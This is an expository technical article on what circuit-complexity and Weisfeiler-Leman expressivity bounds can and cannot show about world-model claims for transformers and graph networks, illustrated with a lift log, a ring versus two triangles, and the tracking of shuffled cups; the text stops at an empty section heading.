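# What expressivity theory can and cannot show about world models inside transformers

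## What a world-model claim says and what an expressivity bound says

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have reported that some transformers do this using an internal model of whatever the symbols describe, such as the pieces on a board or the streets of a city. This is usually called a world model, and it consists of internal variables that represent the state of the thing described, change as that state changes, and help produce the output.

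Expressivity theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies what a network of a given design can compute across all possible settings of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An expressivity bound is a theorem that some setting of the weights computes a given function, or that no setting does. If tracking a certain board required a computation that no transformer can perform, a report of a transformer tracking it perfectly would have to contain an error. Whether a theorem can test a report in this way depends on the exact claim in each, and both claims are narrower than they look.

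For example, a lift serves floors 0, 1 and 2 and starts on floor 0, the ground floor. A network receives a log of button presses, each "up" or "down", and outputs whether the lift is now on the ground floor. Pressing "up" at the top or "down" at the bottom does nothing.

### One forward pass

The network first splits its input into tokens, here one per move. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), the sum of one vector for the token's identity and another for its position. The vectors then go through a series of layers, each with two parts.

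The first part of the layer, attention, carries information between positions. The network computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each, gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the position receives the sum of the values multiplied by these weights. In models that generate text, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The second part, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately.

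Both parts add their output to the vector already at a position, and this running sum is the position's residual stream. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, compare it to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a prediction. The whole run from tokens to one prediction is a forward pass.

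The network has the same number of layers for a log of ten moves as for a log of ten thousand. If it computed each floor from the floor before it, each update would need a later layer than the last, so a dozen layers would allow about a dozen updates. For longer logs, the network needs a shortcut, a computation that reaches the right state in far fewer sequential steps than the log has events.

Two layers of attention are enough to compute the three-floor lift's position from a log of any length, provided that attention can single out one position in the log. Two "up" moves in a row put the lift on floor 2 wherever it was before, and two "down" moves in a row put it on floor 0. After the latest such pair the moves alternate, so the lift only moves between two neighbouring floors. The floor number is therefore the sum of two bits. The first bit is 1 if the latest pair was two ups, and 0 if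 it was two downs or if there has been no pair yet. The second bit is 1 if the last move was "up" and 0 if it was "down". The first layer can mark the pairs, and the second can fetch the latest one.

### Probes and interventions

To find out whether a trained network encodes the floor anywhere, researchers usually start with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the network's activations (the vectors it computes during a forward pass). They run the network on many logs, record the vector at the last position after some layer, and label each vector with the true floor. They then train the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest.

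High accuracy shows that the network contains information about the floor, but not that the network uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates this with the example of a pond. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, a good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, yet nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

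Researchers therefore use a second tool, the intervention. They edit activations and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used the supposed representation. The crudest edit, ablation, switches some neurons off. Activation patching is more informative. A researcher runs the network on a log that ends on floor 2 and stores the vector at the last position, then runs it on a log that ends on floor 0 and overwrites the corresponding vector with the stored one. If the answer flips from "yes" to "no", it depends on something in that vector.

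A failed edit is harder to interpret because the vectors at earlier positions still carry the true history, and later layers can copy it back in. Li and colleagues note that in a transformer that had learned the board game Othello, edits repeated across several layers changed the output more reliably than an edit at one layer.

### Four strengths of claim

"World model" lacks a universally accepted definition, as *Beyond World Models* (2025) observes, and researchers use the term for findings of very different strength. Li and colleagues offer a deliberately minimal one. Let *w* be the world, here the building and its history, and let α be the process that turns *w* into the network's input, here the keeping of the log. Let *f*₁ be the part of the network up to some chosen layer, *g* a probe on that layer, and φ a function that maps the world to a simplified state. The network contains a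 world model if

φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

holds to a good approximation, with φ and *g* both drawn from classes of simple functions that the researcher has fixed in advance. For the lift, φ amounts to looking which floor the lift is on. The right-hand side amounts to running the log through the network and applying the probe. The two routes must give the same floor. Without the demand for simplicity the definition would be empty, since a complicated enough *g* could do all the tracking by itself.

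Two more conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers the state directly from the input. This condition would fail if the log printed the floor after every move. The world model counts as "emergent" only if no simple function recovers the state from the output. This condition would fail if the network's task were to name the floor.

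The weakest claim is that the state can be decoded, meaning that a probe can recover the floor more easily from the model's activations than from the raw log.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the state. Li and colleagues call a world model "causal" when its value predicts some aspect of the output, so that editing the encoded floor changes the answer about the ground floor in the expected way. Philosophers tend to require slightly more. On the mainstream theories that Millière and Buckner summarise, an activation pattern represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. A network meets the last condition if it sometimes encodes the lift as being on floor 1 when the lift is on floor 2, and answers accordingly.

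The next claim is that the updates follow the true transition rules, so "up" takes a represented floor 1 to 2 and leaves a represented 2 where it is. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) includes them in its definition, which requires an internal model of how actions change the state. The lift's shortcut shows that the claim about transition rules is ambiguous. A network that adds the two bits at each position produces a series of floors that obeys the rules perfectly, although it never computes one floor from another. If a researcher edits the sum at the seventh move, the floor at the eighth stays the same, because the network computes it afresh from the log. Anyone who reports that a network "simulates" a system should say whether they mean the series of states or the way the network gets from one state to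 the next.

The strongest claim is that all this holds on inputs of any length or kind. Few experiments come close to showing that. Li and colleagues use the more modest term "local world model" for one that works only for a subset of possible worlds, and they speculate that general-purpose systems will have only local models. In the lift example, a local model might work only for logs of up to forty moves because the training data had none longer.

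### Four complexity classes

Expressivity theorists classify problems by the circuits that solve them. A circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops. Its size is how many gates it has. Its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from an input to the output, which corresponds to sequential time. Since each circuit handles only one input length, theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length *n*, and ask how size and depth grow with *n*. A transformer with a fixed number of layers looks much like a circuit of fixed depth, which is why Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, prefer this classification to older ones based on grammars. In all the circuit classes below, size grows at most polynomially in *n*.

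| Class | What it allows | A small problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR take any number of inputs | Is the three-floor lift on the ground floor after these moves? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Were more than half of the moves "up"? |
| NC1 | Gates with at most two inputs; depth proportional to the logarithm of *n* | Is a bracketed formula such as ((1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1)) true? |
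| Logarithmic space | Programs whose working memory holds only a fixed number of counters or pointers into the input | Every room has a sign to one other room. Does following the signs from room 1 lead to room *n*? |

Each class contains the ones above it. TC0 is provably larger than AC0, because no AC0 family computes majority. A small change to the lift problem also takes it out of AC0. Suppose that "up" from floor 2 leads round to floor 0, and "down" from floor 0 leads to floor 2. Now no pair of moves brings the lift to the same floor from every starting floor. The floor depends on the number of ups minus the number of downs, modulo three, and TC0 circuits can count modulo three over inputs of every length, but AC0 circuits cannot. The building still has three floors and two buttons, and a probe would still be used to detect the same three values.

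Researchers conjecture that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the inclusion of TC0 in logarithmic space as one that nobody has shown to be strict. NC1 lies between the two, so a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would also have shown that this inclusion is strict. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow judges, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that it provides no technique for separating traditional classes like these.

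Most complexity theorists expect the conjecture to hold, but a month earlier they had been wrong about a comparable one, the exponential-time hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables. Many hardness results relied on it until OpenAI refuted it, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. The theorems that place transformers within AC0 or TC0 do not depend on that hypothesis. But any result that requires TC0 and NC1 to differ should state the condition "unless TC0 equals NC1."

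### What a bound excludes

Where transformers fall among these classes depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results showing that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a constant number of bits recognises only languages in AC0, where a language is the set of inputs that get the answer "yes". If the number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the input length, the upper bound rises to TC0, because a constant-depth threshold circuit can simulate each layer. Logarithmic growth is slow. For an input of 256,000 tokens, the base-two logarithm of the length is about 18.

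A negative bound means that, for a fixed architecture, number of layers and precision, *every* setting of the weights has *some* input, of some length *n*, on which the network's answer differs from *f*. Such a bound is hard to prove. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among much else, that "every possible set of weights would fail". For the wrap-around lift with constant precision, the bound is a theorem that doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. With logarithmic precision, the bound no longer holds.

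Under the theorem, every network fails at some length, but that length may depend on the network's weights. One network might fail at 50 moves and another at 50 million, so the theorem can't be used to predict where a particular model will fail. It also doesn't give a failure rate. Errors must keep occurring at greater lengths, because a circuit family could hard-wire any finite list of exceptions, but they may be rare enough that a measured accuracy of 99.9 per cent is compatible with the bound.

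The bound rules nothing out for inputs up to a fixed length unless it also limits the network's size. A wide enough network of fixed depth could store a table with the right answer for each of the 2,097,151 possible logs of at most twenty moves. The same is true of every function, however hard it becomes as inputs grow longer. This is also why Li and colleagues refuse to infer a world model from perfect behaviour. A program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards from a lookup table of move sequences is always right but has no model of the game in any useful sense.

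Taking circuit size into account makes finite statements possible, and the wrap-around lift gives one with a short proof. The shallowest useful circuits have a layer of AND gates feeding one OR gate, with each AND gate checking some of the moves. Changing any single move in a log changes the final floor, so an AND gate that accepts a log ending on the ground floor must check every move. If it skipped one, it would also accept a log that ends elsewhere. Each AND gate therefore covers exactly one log, so no circuit of this depth improves on the table. The circuit needs as many AND gates as there are logs that end on the ground floor, roughly a third of 2 to the power *n*, or about 358 million for thirty moves. Deeper circuits can use fewer gates, but at any constant depth the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed still grows faster than every polynomial. The containments in Kolaitis and Sengupta's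 survey describe the limit and give no such figure for a particular trained model.

In practice there is a further loophole, because a company that wants its model to handle longer inputs can train a larger one, and the new weights need not follow from the old by any simple rule. Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) treats trained networks this way, as families with an unrelated circuit for each input length. Theorists can prove very little about constant-depth threshold circuits of this kind. As of 2025, they had not even ruled out that such circuits can solve every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time.

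### From a theorem to a test

A computation is *ruled out* for a class of networks if no setting of the weights performs it at every input length. It is *permitted* if some setting does, as with the two-layer solution for the ordinary lift. It is *present* in a given network if that network performs it, which only experiments on the trained network can establish. Showing that a computation is permitted does not even show that it is learnable, because training may never find the weights that perform it.

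Expressivity theory can therefore test a world-model claim only by ruling it out. Suppose a linear probe can read the state of some system from a network at every input length. Then the network and the probe together compute that state, and the probe adds at most one step of weighted sums and thresholds. If a theorem shows that networks of that design cannot compute the state even with the extra step, the supposition is false. This argument doesn't depend on whether the network uses the state causally or updates it correctly, so it applies even to the weakest world-model claim, as long as the claim covers all input lengths.

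An expressivity bound usually doesn't contradict a world-model claim, most often because the experimenters decoded a state from inputs up to some length and claimed nothing about longer ones.

The network may also fall outside the theorem's assumptions. The bounds above concern a single forward pass, but a model that writes out intermediate steps gets a new pass for every token. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers with a polynomial number of such tokens and a simplified form of attention recognise exactly the languages that ordinary computers can decide in polynomial time. The theorem may also depend on the assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1, in which case the conclusion depends on it too.

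The subtlest problem is that the theorem and the experiment may concern different functions. Suppose that in every log given to the network, the wrap-around lift returned to the ground floor at every tenth move. The current floor would then depend on at most nine moves. An AC0 circuit can compute that, and a probe would score perfectly. The theorem about arbitrary logs would still be true, but it would not apply to these restricted ones.

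## Pairs of graphs that a network cannot tell apart

The circuit bounds on transformers describe what happens as inputs grow, but they don't give a length at which a particular model must fail. A stricter kind of bound applies to networks that take graphs as input. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, such as junctions and streets or atoms and bonds. For certain pairs of different graphs, a network gives the same output whatever its weights are. In one such pair, each graph has only six nodes, and the proof takes a few lines and doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

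### A ring and two triangles

The first graph is a ring of six identical nodes, and the second is two separate triangles made from six such nodes. Both graphs have six edges, and every node has two neighbours. They differ in whether they contain triangles and whether they are connected.

The simplest Weisfeiler-Leman test, known as 1-WL or colour refinement, compares two graphs by recolouring their nodes in rounds. A node's first colour represents its features. In each round, two nodes get the same new colour if and only if they had the same old colour and the same number of neighbours of each colour. If the two graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different graphs.

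For example, the test needs only one round to distinguish a path of four nodes from a star with one centre and three tips. All the nodes start white. The path has two nodes with one white neighbour and two nodes with two, while the star has three nodes with one white neighbour and one node with three, so the counts differ.

On the ring and the triangles, all twelve nodes again start white. In the first round, every node has two white neighbours, so all twelve get the same new colour, say grey. In the second round, every node is grey and has two grey neighbours, so all twelve still share a colour. The same happens in every later round, so the colours never distinguish one node from another.

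The same is true of any two graphs of equal size in which all nodes look alike and have the same number of neighbours. Such graphs are rare among all possible graphs. As the number of nodes grows, the share of graphs that 1-WL can distinguish from every other graph tends to one. But regular patterns are common in things people build and draw, such as street grids and game boards, and in crystals.

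### From colours to message passing

In a message-passing network, each node repeatedly updates its vector from its neighbours' vectors. Write *h*ᵥ for the vector at node *v*. One layer computes

new *h*ᵥ = *U*( *h*ᵥ, sum over all neighbours *w* of *M*(*h*ᵥ, *h*w) )

where *M* and *U* are small neural networks with the same weights at every node. If the network has to classify the whole graph, it adds up or averages the final vectors, a step called pooling. Müller and Morris (2024), in *Aligning Transformers with Weisfeiler-Leman*, use an especially bare version in which each node adds twice the sum of its neighbours' vectors to its own and sends the result through a feed-forward network. The factor of two matters. Without it, a node with vector *a* and one neighbour with vector *b* would get the same sum as a node with vector *b* and one neighbour with vector *a*.

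Such a network gives the same vector to any two nodes that 1-WL leaves with the same colour. The proof is by induction on the layers. Before the first layer, nodes of the same colour have the same features and hence the same vector. Suppose that nodes with the same colour after *t* rounds have the same vector after *t* layers. If two nodes still share a colour after round *t* + 1, then by the recolouring rule they shared a colour after round *t*, and their neighbours had the same colours in the same numbers. So the two nodes had equal vectors after layer *t*, and their neighbours' vectors were also equal, up to order. The sums over their neighbours are therefore equal, *U* receives the same input for both nodes, and their new vectors are equal. If two graphs have the same number of nodes of every colour, pooling also gives the same result for both.

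The argument holds for every choice of *M* and *U*, so a wider network or more training doesn't help. In 2019, Xu and colleagues and Morris and colleagues each published the bound and proved a converse, that a message-passing network with suitable weights separates everything that 1-WL separates. Because of the bound, the network produces twelve identical vectors at every layer for the ring and the triangles.

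Giving each node a unique name as an input feature removes the symmetry, so this bound no longer applies. Loukas showed in 2020 that a message-passing network with such names can compute anything a computer can, given enough layers and wide enough vectors. Loukas also found that for many problems, the product of depth and width has to grow as a power of the number of nodes.

This is because information can only travel along edges. If *c* edges connect two halves of a graph and each vector has *w* entries of *p* bits, *d* layers can carry at most 2*cdwp* bits between the halves. If two people, each holding one half, would have to exchange *B* bits to find the answer, then *dwp* must be at least *B*/(2*c*).

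Finding a ring of five nodes is a problem of this kind. Suppose each half of the graph has two groups of *m* nodes and its own pattern of edges between them, drawn from *m*² possible edges. A path through one extra node links each node in one half's first group to its counterpart in the other half. A single edge links each pair of counterparts in the second groups. A ring of five then exists exactly when some edge is present in both patterns. Two people who each hold one pattern need to exchange about *m*² bits to find out whether the patterns share an edge. The graph has 5*m* nodes, and 2*m* edges cross the divide, so *dwp* has to be at least *m*/4, or a twentieth of the number of nodes.

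This gives a numerical but weak bound for a particular network. A network with eight layers, vectors of 64 entries and 16 bits per entry has *dwp* = 8,192, so the argument excludes it only for graphs of more than about 160,000 nodes, while the bound from symmetry already applies to graphs of six nodes.

### Statements with two variables

We can also use logic to describe which graphs 1-WL cannot separate. Statements about a graph can be built from "*x* and *y* share an edge", the words "and", "or" and "not", and counting phrases such as "there are at least three nodes *y* such that". Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved in 1992 that 1-WL fails to separate two graphs exactly when every such statement that uses at most two variables is true of both graphs or false of both.

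A statement with two variables can describe more than two nodes, because it can reuse a name once the first use is over. "Node *x* has at least three neighbours that each have at least five neighbours" becomes "there are at least three *y* that share an edge with *x*, such that at least five *x* share an edge with *y*", where the second *x* stands for any neighbour of *y*. But "*x* lies in a triangle" requires a *y* and a *z* that share an edge with each other and with *x*, so all three names are in use at once. The example of the ring and the triangles proves that no rewording can express this with two variables.

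Barceló and colleagues extended this to networks in 2020. Of the node properties that first-order logic can define, a plain message-passing network can compute exactly those with a definition in which every counting phrase ranges over the neighbours of the node last mentioned. A network that also sums over all nodes in the graph at each layer can compute every property that has a two-variable definition. So before training a probe for a relation, a researcher can write down its definition and count the variables. If every possible definition needs at least three, the network cannot compute the relation on all graphs.

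### Pairs, triples and longer tuples

The stronger test k-WL colours ordered lists of *k* nodes instead of single nodes. The first colour of a list records which of its nodes coincide and which share an edge. The numbering of these tests is awkward, because 2-WL turns out to be no stronger than 1-WL, as Müller and Morris note. A variant called the folklore test, or 2-FWL, also colours pairs but is as strong as 3-WL. Müller, Kusuma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Graph Transformers*, give its rule. The new colour of a pair (*i*, *j*) depends on its old colour and on the multiset of all

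( colour of (*i*, *l*), colour of (*l*, *j*) )

where *l* runs through every node of the graph.

One round of this separates the ring from the triangles. Let *i* and *j* share an edge. In a triangle, the third corner *l* shares an edge with both, so it contributes (edge, edge). In the ring, no node shares an edge with both, so one node contributes (edge, no edge) and another contributes (no edge, edge). Ordinary 2-WL puts the colours of (*i*, *l*) and (*l*, *j*) into two separate multisets, so it records that *i* and *j* each have one other neighbour, but not whether it is the same node.

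The folklore test on pairs corresponds to the logic with three variables. Müller and colleagues illustrate the benefit with family relations. "*x* is a grandmother of *z*" means that *x* is the mother of some *y* who is the mother of *z*. A network that keeps a vector for each pair of people can store this relation at the pair (*x*, *z*) and use it in a later layer to build "great-grandmother" without needing a fourth variable.

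The computation these tests require grows quickly with *k*. A graph with 1,000 nodes has a billion triples. The number of rounds also matters, because a network with ten layers performs at most ten of them. Each round before the colours settle must split at least one colour, so k-WL on *n* nodes settles after at most *n*ᵏ − 1 rounds. Grohe, Lichter and Neuen (2023), in *The Iteration Number of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm*, lowered this limit to the order of *kn*ᵏ⁻¹ log *n* for *k* of at least 3. The lower limit still far exceeds the number of layers in any practical network.

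No *k* is enough for all graphs. For every *k*, Cai, Fürer and Immerman constructed two different graphs that k-WL cannot separate. *Weisfeiler-Leman Is Incomplete on Simple Spectrum Graphs, so Canonicalize Them* (2026) proves that no *k* is enough even for graphs whose matrices have no repeated eigenvalue, although an ordinary algorithm can compare two such graphs in time proportional to the cube of their size. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) shows that, when 3-SAT formulas are drawn as graphs, no level of the hierarchy separates all satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones, although graph networks can do so on random and planar formulas.

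These tests are limited because they treat indistinguishable nodes alike. An ordinary program can pick one of six identical nodes, call it the first, and continue from there. Logicians have studied what a program can compute without making such a choice. In their main model, choiceless polynomial time, a program can build sets of nodes, sets of those sets, and so on. Dawar, Richerby and Rossman showed in *Choiceless Polynomial Time, Counting and the Cai–Fürer–Immerman Graphs* that this is enough to solve the problem that Cai, Fürer and Immerman designed their graphs to pose.

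In October 2026, an internal OpenAI model produced new results on both subjects, as part of the release announced in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists one group of papers that separates choiceless computation with counting from polynomial time, so even these programs cannot solve some graph problems that have efficient solutions. Another group concerns the computational complexity of Weisfeiler-Leman refinement, or how hard the colours are to compute. Neither group changes the bounds on networks here, because a test's recolouring rule determines which graphs it separates, and anyone can check the ring and the triangles by hand.

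### Attention over a set of nodes

A transformer can also take a graph as input, with one token per node. Edges determine which nodes send vectors to each other in a message-passing network, whereas every token in a transformer can attend to every other. Without positional information, attention treats its input as a set. If the tokens for the six identical nodes contain nothing about edges, the transformer cannot distinguish the ring from six nodes with no edges at all. Which graphs it can distinguish therefore depends on what the designer adds to the tokens, usually called a structural or positional encoding.

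Müller and Morris showed that a transformer can match 1-WL if each node's features include its number of neighbours and an encoding from which attention can recover the edges. Recovering the edges means that some choice of query and key weights makes a node's attention scores highest exactly at its neighbours. Scaling up those scores makes the softmax put nearly all its weight on the neighbours, split equally, so the node receives their average. The feed-forward network then multiplies this average by the number of neighbours to get the sum. One layer of an ordinary transformer can therefore perform one step of message passing, which lets the transformer follow 1-WL round by round.

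This result gives a lower bound on the network's power. The encoding can come from eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix made from the edges and the number of neighbours each node has. These eigenvectors depend on the whole graph. The Laplacian has the eigenvalue zero once for each separate piece of a graph, so once for the ring and twice for the two triangles. A network that receives such an encoding may be able to detect the difference directly from its input.

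For higher *k*, Müller and Morris use one token for each list of *k* nodes and obtain at least the power of k-WL. An earlier construction by other researchers needed 203 attention heads to be provably more powerful than 1-WL. Müller and Morris point out that GPT-3 has only 96.

The Edge Transformer gets its power from its attention mechanism. It keeps one vector for each pair of nodes. To update the pair (*i*, *j*), it multiplies a transformed vector for (*i*, *l*) entry by entry with one for (*l*, *j*) for every node *l*, then adds up the products with attention weights. This is the folklore rule on pairs with a weighted sum in place of the multiset. Müller and colleagues prove that the architecture has exactly the power of 3-WL, without any positional encoding. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes, compared with the sixth power for earlier transformers of the same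 strength. The theorem holds for any fixed graph size, and the weights that reach 3-WL may differ between sizes.

Jahin, Knoblock and Pujara (2026) prove in *A Weisfeiler-Leman Characterization of Global-Attention Graph Transformers for Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* that, for a broad class of architectures, attention between all nodes adds nothing that messages between neighbours lack. A mixed-integer program is the problem of finding the best values for a set of variables under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Its graph has a node for each variable, a node for each constraint, and an edge wherever a variable appears in a constraint. The networks they study turn this graph into an embedding, a single vector that other software can use to predict how hard the program is or whether it has a solution.

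The proof extends the one for message passing. If 1-WL cannot separate two graphs, their nodes can be paired off so that each node has a partner of the same colour in the other graph. A node's output from global attention depends only on its own vector and on sums over all nodes, and these sums are the same in both graphs. Partners therefore still have equal vectors after attention. The other parts of the architecture also keep partners' vectors equal, so the two graphs end up with the same embedding.

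This can matter in practice, for example when a network predicts whether an integer program has a solution. If each of the six nodes has a variable that must be 0 or 1, and the two variables at the ends of each edge must add up to 1, then alternating zeros and ones solve the program on the ring, but no assignment solves it on the two triangles. The graph of variables and constraints is one ring of twelve nodes for the first program and two rings of six for the second, and 1-WL cannot separate them. A network of this class must make the same prediction for both programs, so it is wrong about one of them.

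### A probe for triangles

Suppose that a researcher trains a message-passing network on social networks, and a probe on its node vectors predicts with 95 per cent accuracy whether a node lies in a triangle. The probe can reach that accuracy even though the vectors don't encode membership in a triangle. On the ring and the two triangles, all twelve nodes have the same vector, so the probe gives the same answer for each and is right on exactly half of them. Its accuracy on the social networks probably comes from a property that 1-WL can detect and that correlates with triangles in the data. For example, a person with many friends usually has two who know each other, so a probe could be fairly accurate using only the number of neighbours.

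The theorem refutes only the claim about all graphs. On a particular data set, the colours may determine the answer, in which case a probe can be right every time. To find out what a good score means, a researcher needs pairs of graphs that have the same colours but different triangles.

Swapping edges in ordinary data can produce such pairs. The swap starts with two edges *a*–*b* and *c*–*d* on four different nodes, where *a* and *c* have the same settled colour and so do *b* and *d*. If *a*–*d* and *c*–*b* are not already edges, they can replace the original two. Each of the four nodes loses a neighbour and gains another of the same colour, so every node in the graph keeps its colour in every round. A message-passing network must therefore give every node the same vector as before. The triangles can change, however, and one such swap turns the two triangles into the ring. If a node's membership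 in a triangle changes, the probe is wrong about that node either before or after the swap. If the vectors change by more than rounding error, something in the input or the code breaks the symmetry, and the theorem doesn't cover that network.

The swap needs nodes that share a colour. Jahin and colleagues found such nodes in 12.0 per cent of random set-cover programs and 6.3 per cent of random auction programs, two standard families of test problems. They found no whole programs with matching colours among 7,140 pairs of the same shape in each family. In *Scaling Weisfeiler-Leman Expressiveness Analysis to Massive Graphs with GPUs*, Biondi (2026) reports settled colourings of graphs with over 30 billion edges, so finding nodes of the same colour is feasible even on very large graphs.

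Jahin and colleagues also tested their theorem in experiments. Graphs of variables and constraints contain no triangles, so the researchers built 14 pairs in which one graph is a single long ring and the other is several separate rings of four nodes. They added one pair in which every node has three neighbours. Ten networks, some with trained weights and some with random ones, each gave the two graphs in every pair the same embedding to within about 6 × 10⁻⁸, the rounding error of the arithmetic. Enlarging one network from about ten thousand to 2.5 million parameters did not change the result.

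They then gave the networks a structural encoding as extra input. For each node, it contains the probabilities that a random walk from the node is back after two steps, three steps, and so on. After four steps, a walker on a long ring is back with probability 3/8 and a walker on a ring of four with probability 1/2, so the encoding separates these pairs by itself. (For the six-node ring and the triangles, three steps are enough, with probabilities 0 and 1/4.)

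| Measurement by Jahin and colleagues | Plain input | With random-walk encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with identical embeddings | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Loss after training a network to tell the members of each pair apart (0.6931 is pure guessing) | 0.6931 | about 0.0008 |
| *R*² of a probe for the number of separate pieces, on graphs that 1-WL cannot separate | −0.01 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy of a classifier for connectivity | 0.34 to 0.39, near chance | 0.97 to 1.00 for five networks of six |

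*R*² is the share of the variation that a probe predicts, and zero means it does no better than guessing the average. Given the theorem, the score of −0.01 had to be near zero, so it mostly confirms that the experiment works. The same kind of probe scored 0.23 on 300 random programs with plain input. The number of pieces hardly varied in those programs, with a variance of 0.22 against 26.37 in the other set. Where it did vary, the extra pieces may have been stray nodes or small fragments, which 1-WL can detect. A researcher who tested only on random programs might have reported a weak representation of the number of pieces.

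The improvement in the right-hand column comes from the extra information that the encoding adds to the input. This encoding also fails to distinguish some graphs. Jahin and colleagues constructed two graphs, each with twelve constraints, that 1-WL cannot separate and whose return probabilities agree for every even number of steps up to 16. In graphs of this kind, a walker cannot return to its starting point after an odd number of steps, so the return probabilities for odd numbers of steps are all zero.

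### Graphs written out as text

These limits don't apply to a language model that reads "1-2, 2-3, 3-4, 4-5, 5-6, 6-1", because the text gives each node a name. A test that starts with a different colour for each of the six nodes can distinguish the ring from the triangles. The proof relies on symmetry between nodes, which the names remove before the first layer. Jahin and colleagues therefore exclude from their theorem any network that uses an order based on node identifiers.

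The drawback is that the same graph now has many descriptions. With the names 1 to 6, there are 60 ways to number a ring and 10 ways to number two triangles. The six edges can come in 720 orders, and each edge can be written in two directions, which gives 64 combinations. A ring of six nodes therefore has 2,764,800 different edge lists, and the two triangles have 460,800. A message-passing network without names gives the same answer for every description of a graph because of how it is built. A language model has to learn that these lists describe the same graph, and it may learn this only for the kinds of list in its training data.

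Random numbers as node features separated all 15 pairs in the experiments by Jahin and colleagues. They favour no node over another on average, but the output of any single run depends on the numbers drawn.

The edge swap therefore cannot refute a claim that a language model represents a graph, but researchers can test the claim by renumbering the nodes instead. A probe that detects whether node 3 lies in a triangle should still work after the researcher shuffles the order of the edges and swaps the node names, and its answer should follow the node to its new name. If the probe works only when the edge list is sorted, it is detecting a property of the list rather than of the graph.

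The circuit bounds do apply to such a model, and they rank problems differently. Finding a triangle in an edge list means checking every set of three nodes for three edges. There are 20 such sets for six nodes and roughly *n*³/6 for *n* nodes, and a circuit can check them all at once. Triangle detection on a numbered list is therefore in AC0, the smallest of the circuit classes, even though no message-passing network without node names can detect triangles on all graphs. Deciding whether a path connects two nodes is harder, because the path can pass through every node in the graph.

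## Tracking shuffled objects: what a fixed number of layers forbids

Each move in a list of moves acts on the result of the earlier ones, whereas the triangles in an edge list don't depend on one another. The standard example is tracking a row of shuffled cups, and the best-known bound on what a transformer can track comes from this problem.

Five cups, A to E, stand in places 1 to 5. The first move swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, the second swaps those in places 2 and 3, and the third swaps those in places 1 and 5. The row changes from ABCDE to BACDE, then to BCADE, then to ECADB. Together, the three moves make one shuffle that sends the cup in place 1 to place 3, 2 to 5, 3 to 2, and 5 to 1, and leaves the cup in place 4 where it is. The order of the moves matters, since doing the second move before the first would make the final row EABDC. But the moves can be grouped in any way, so someone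 who has seen only the last two can combine them first and apply the result to BACDE later.

Five cups in a row can be shuffled in 120 ways, including leaving them all in place. These shuffles form a group called S5, which means that any two combine into another shuffle in the group and each can be undone. The word problem of S5 is to find the single shuffle equivalent to a list of *n* shuffles. That shuffle and the starting order determine where every cup ends up.

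### Barrington's theorem

In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that the word problem of S5 is NC1-complete. This means that the problem is in NC1 and that AC0 circuits can translate every other NC1 problem into it.

The translation from logical formulas to lists of shuffles relies on commutators, as Miles (2013) notes in *Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC1*. The commutator of two shuffles is the result of doing the first, doing the second, undoing the first and undoing the second. Let α move every cup one place to the right, with the last cup going to place 1. Let β send the cup in place 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 to 1. Suppose one list of moves has the same effect as α if a statement *p* is true and no effect if *p* is false, and another list does the same for *q* and β. The combined list consists of the list for *p*, the list for *q*, the moves that undo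 the first list, and the moves that undo the second. If either statement is false, everything cancels and the cups end where they started. If both are true, the cup in place 1 ends in 3, 3 in 2, 2 in 5, 5 in 4, and 4 in 1. The combined list therefore computes "*p* and *q*".

The result is again a cycle through all five places, so fixed shuffles before and after the list can turn it into α or β for use in a larger formula. "Not" takes one more fixed shuffle at the end, and "or" can be built from "and" and "not". The fixed shuffles merge into neighbouring moves, so each level of the formula makes the list at most four times as long. The formula ((1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1)) has two levels and becomes a list of 16 moves. An NC1 circuit has depth proportional to log *n*, so its list has polynomial length. Each move depends on at most one bit of the input. A device that can follow five cups through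 any list can therefore solve every problem in NC1.

### Simulating a transformer with threshold gates

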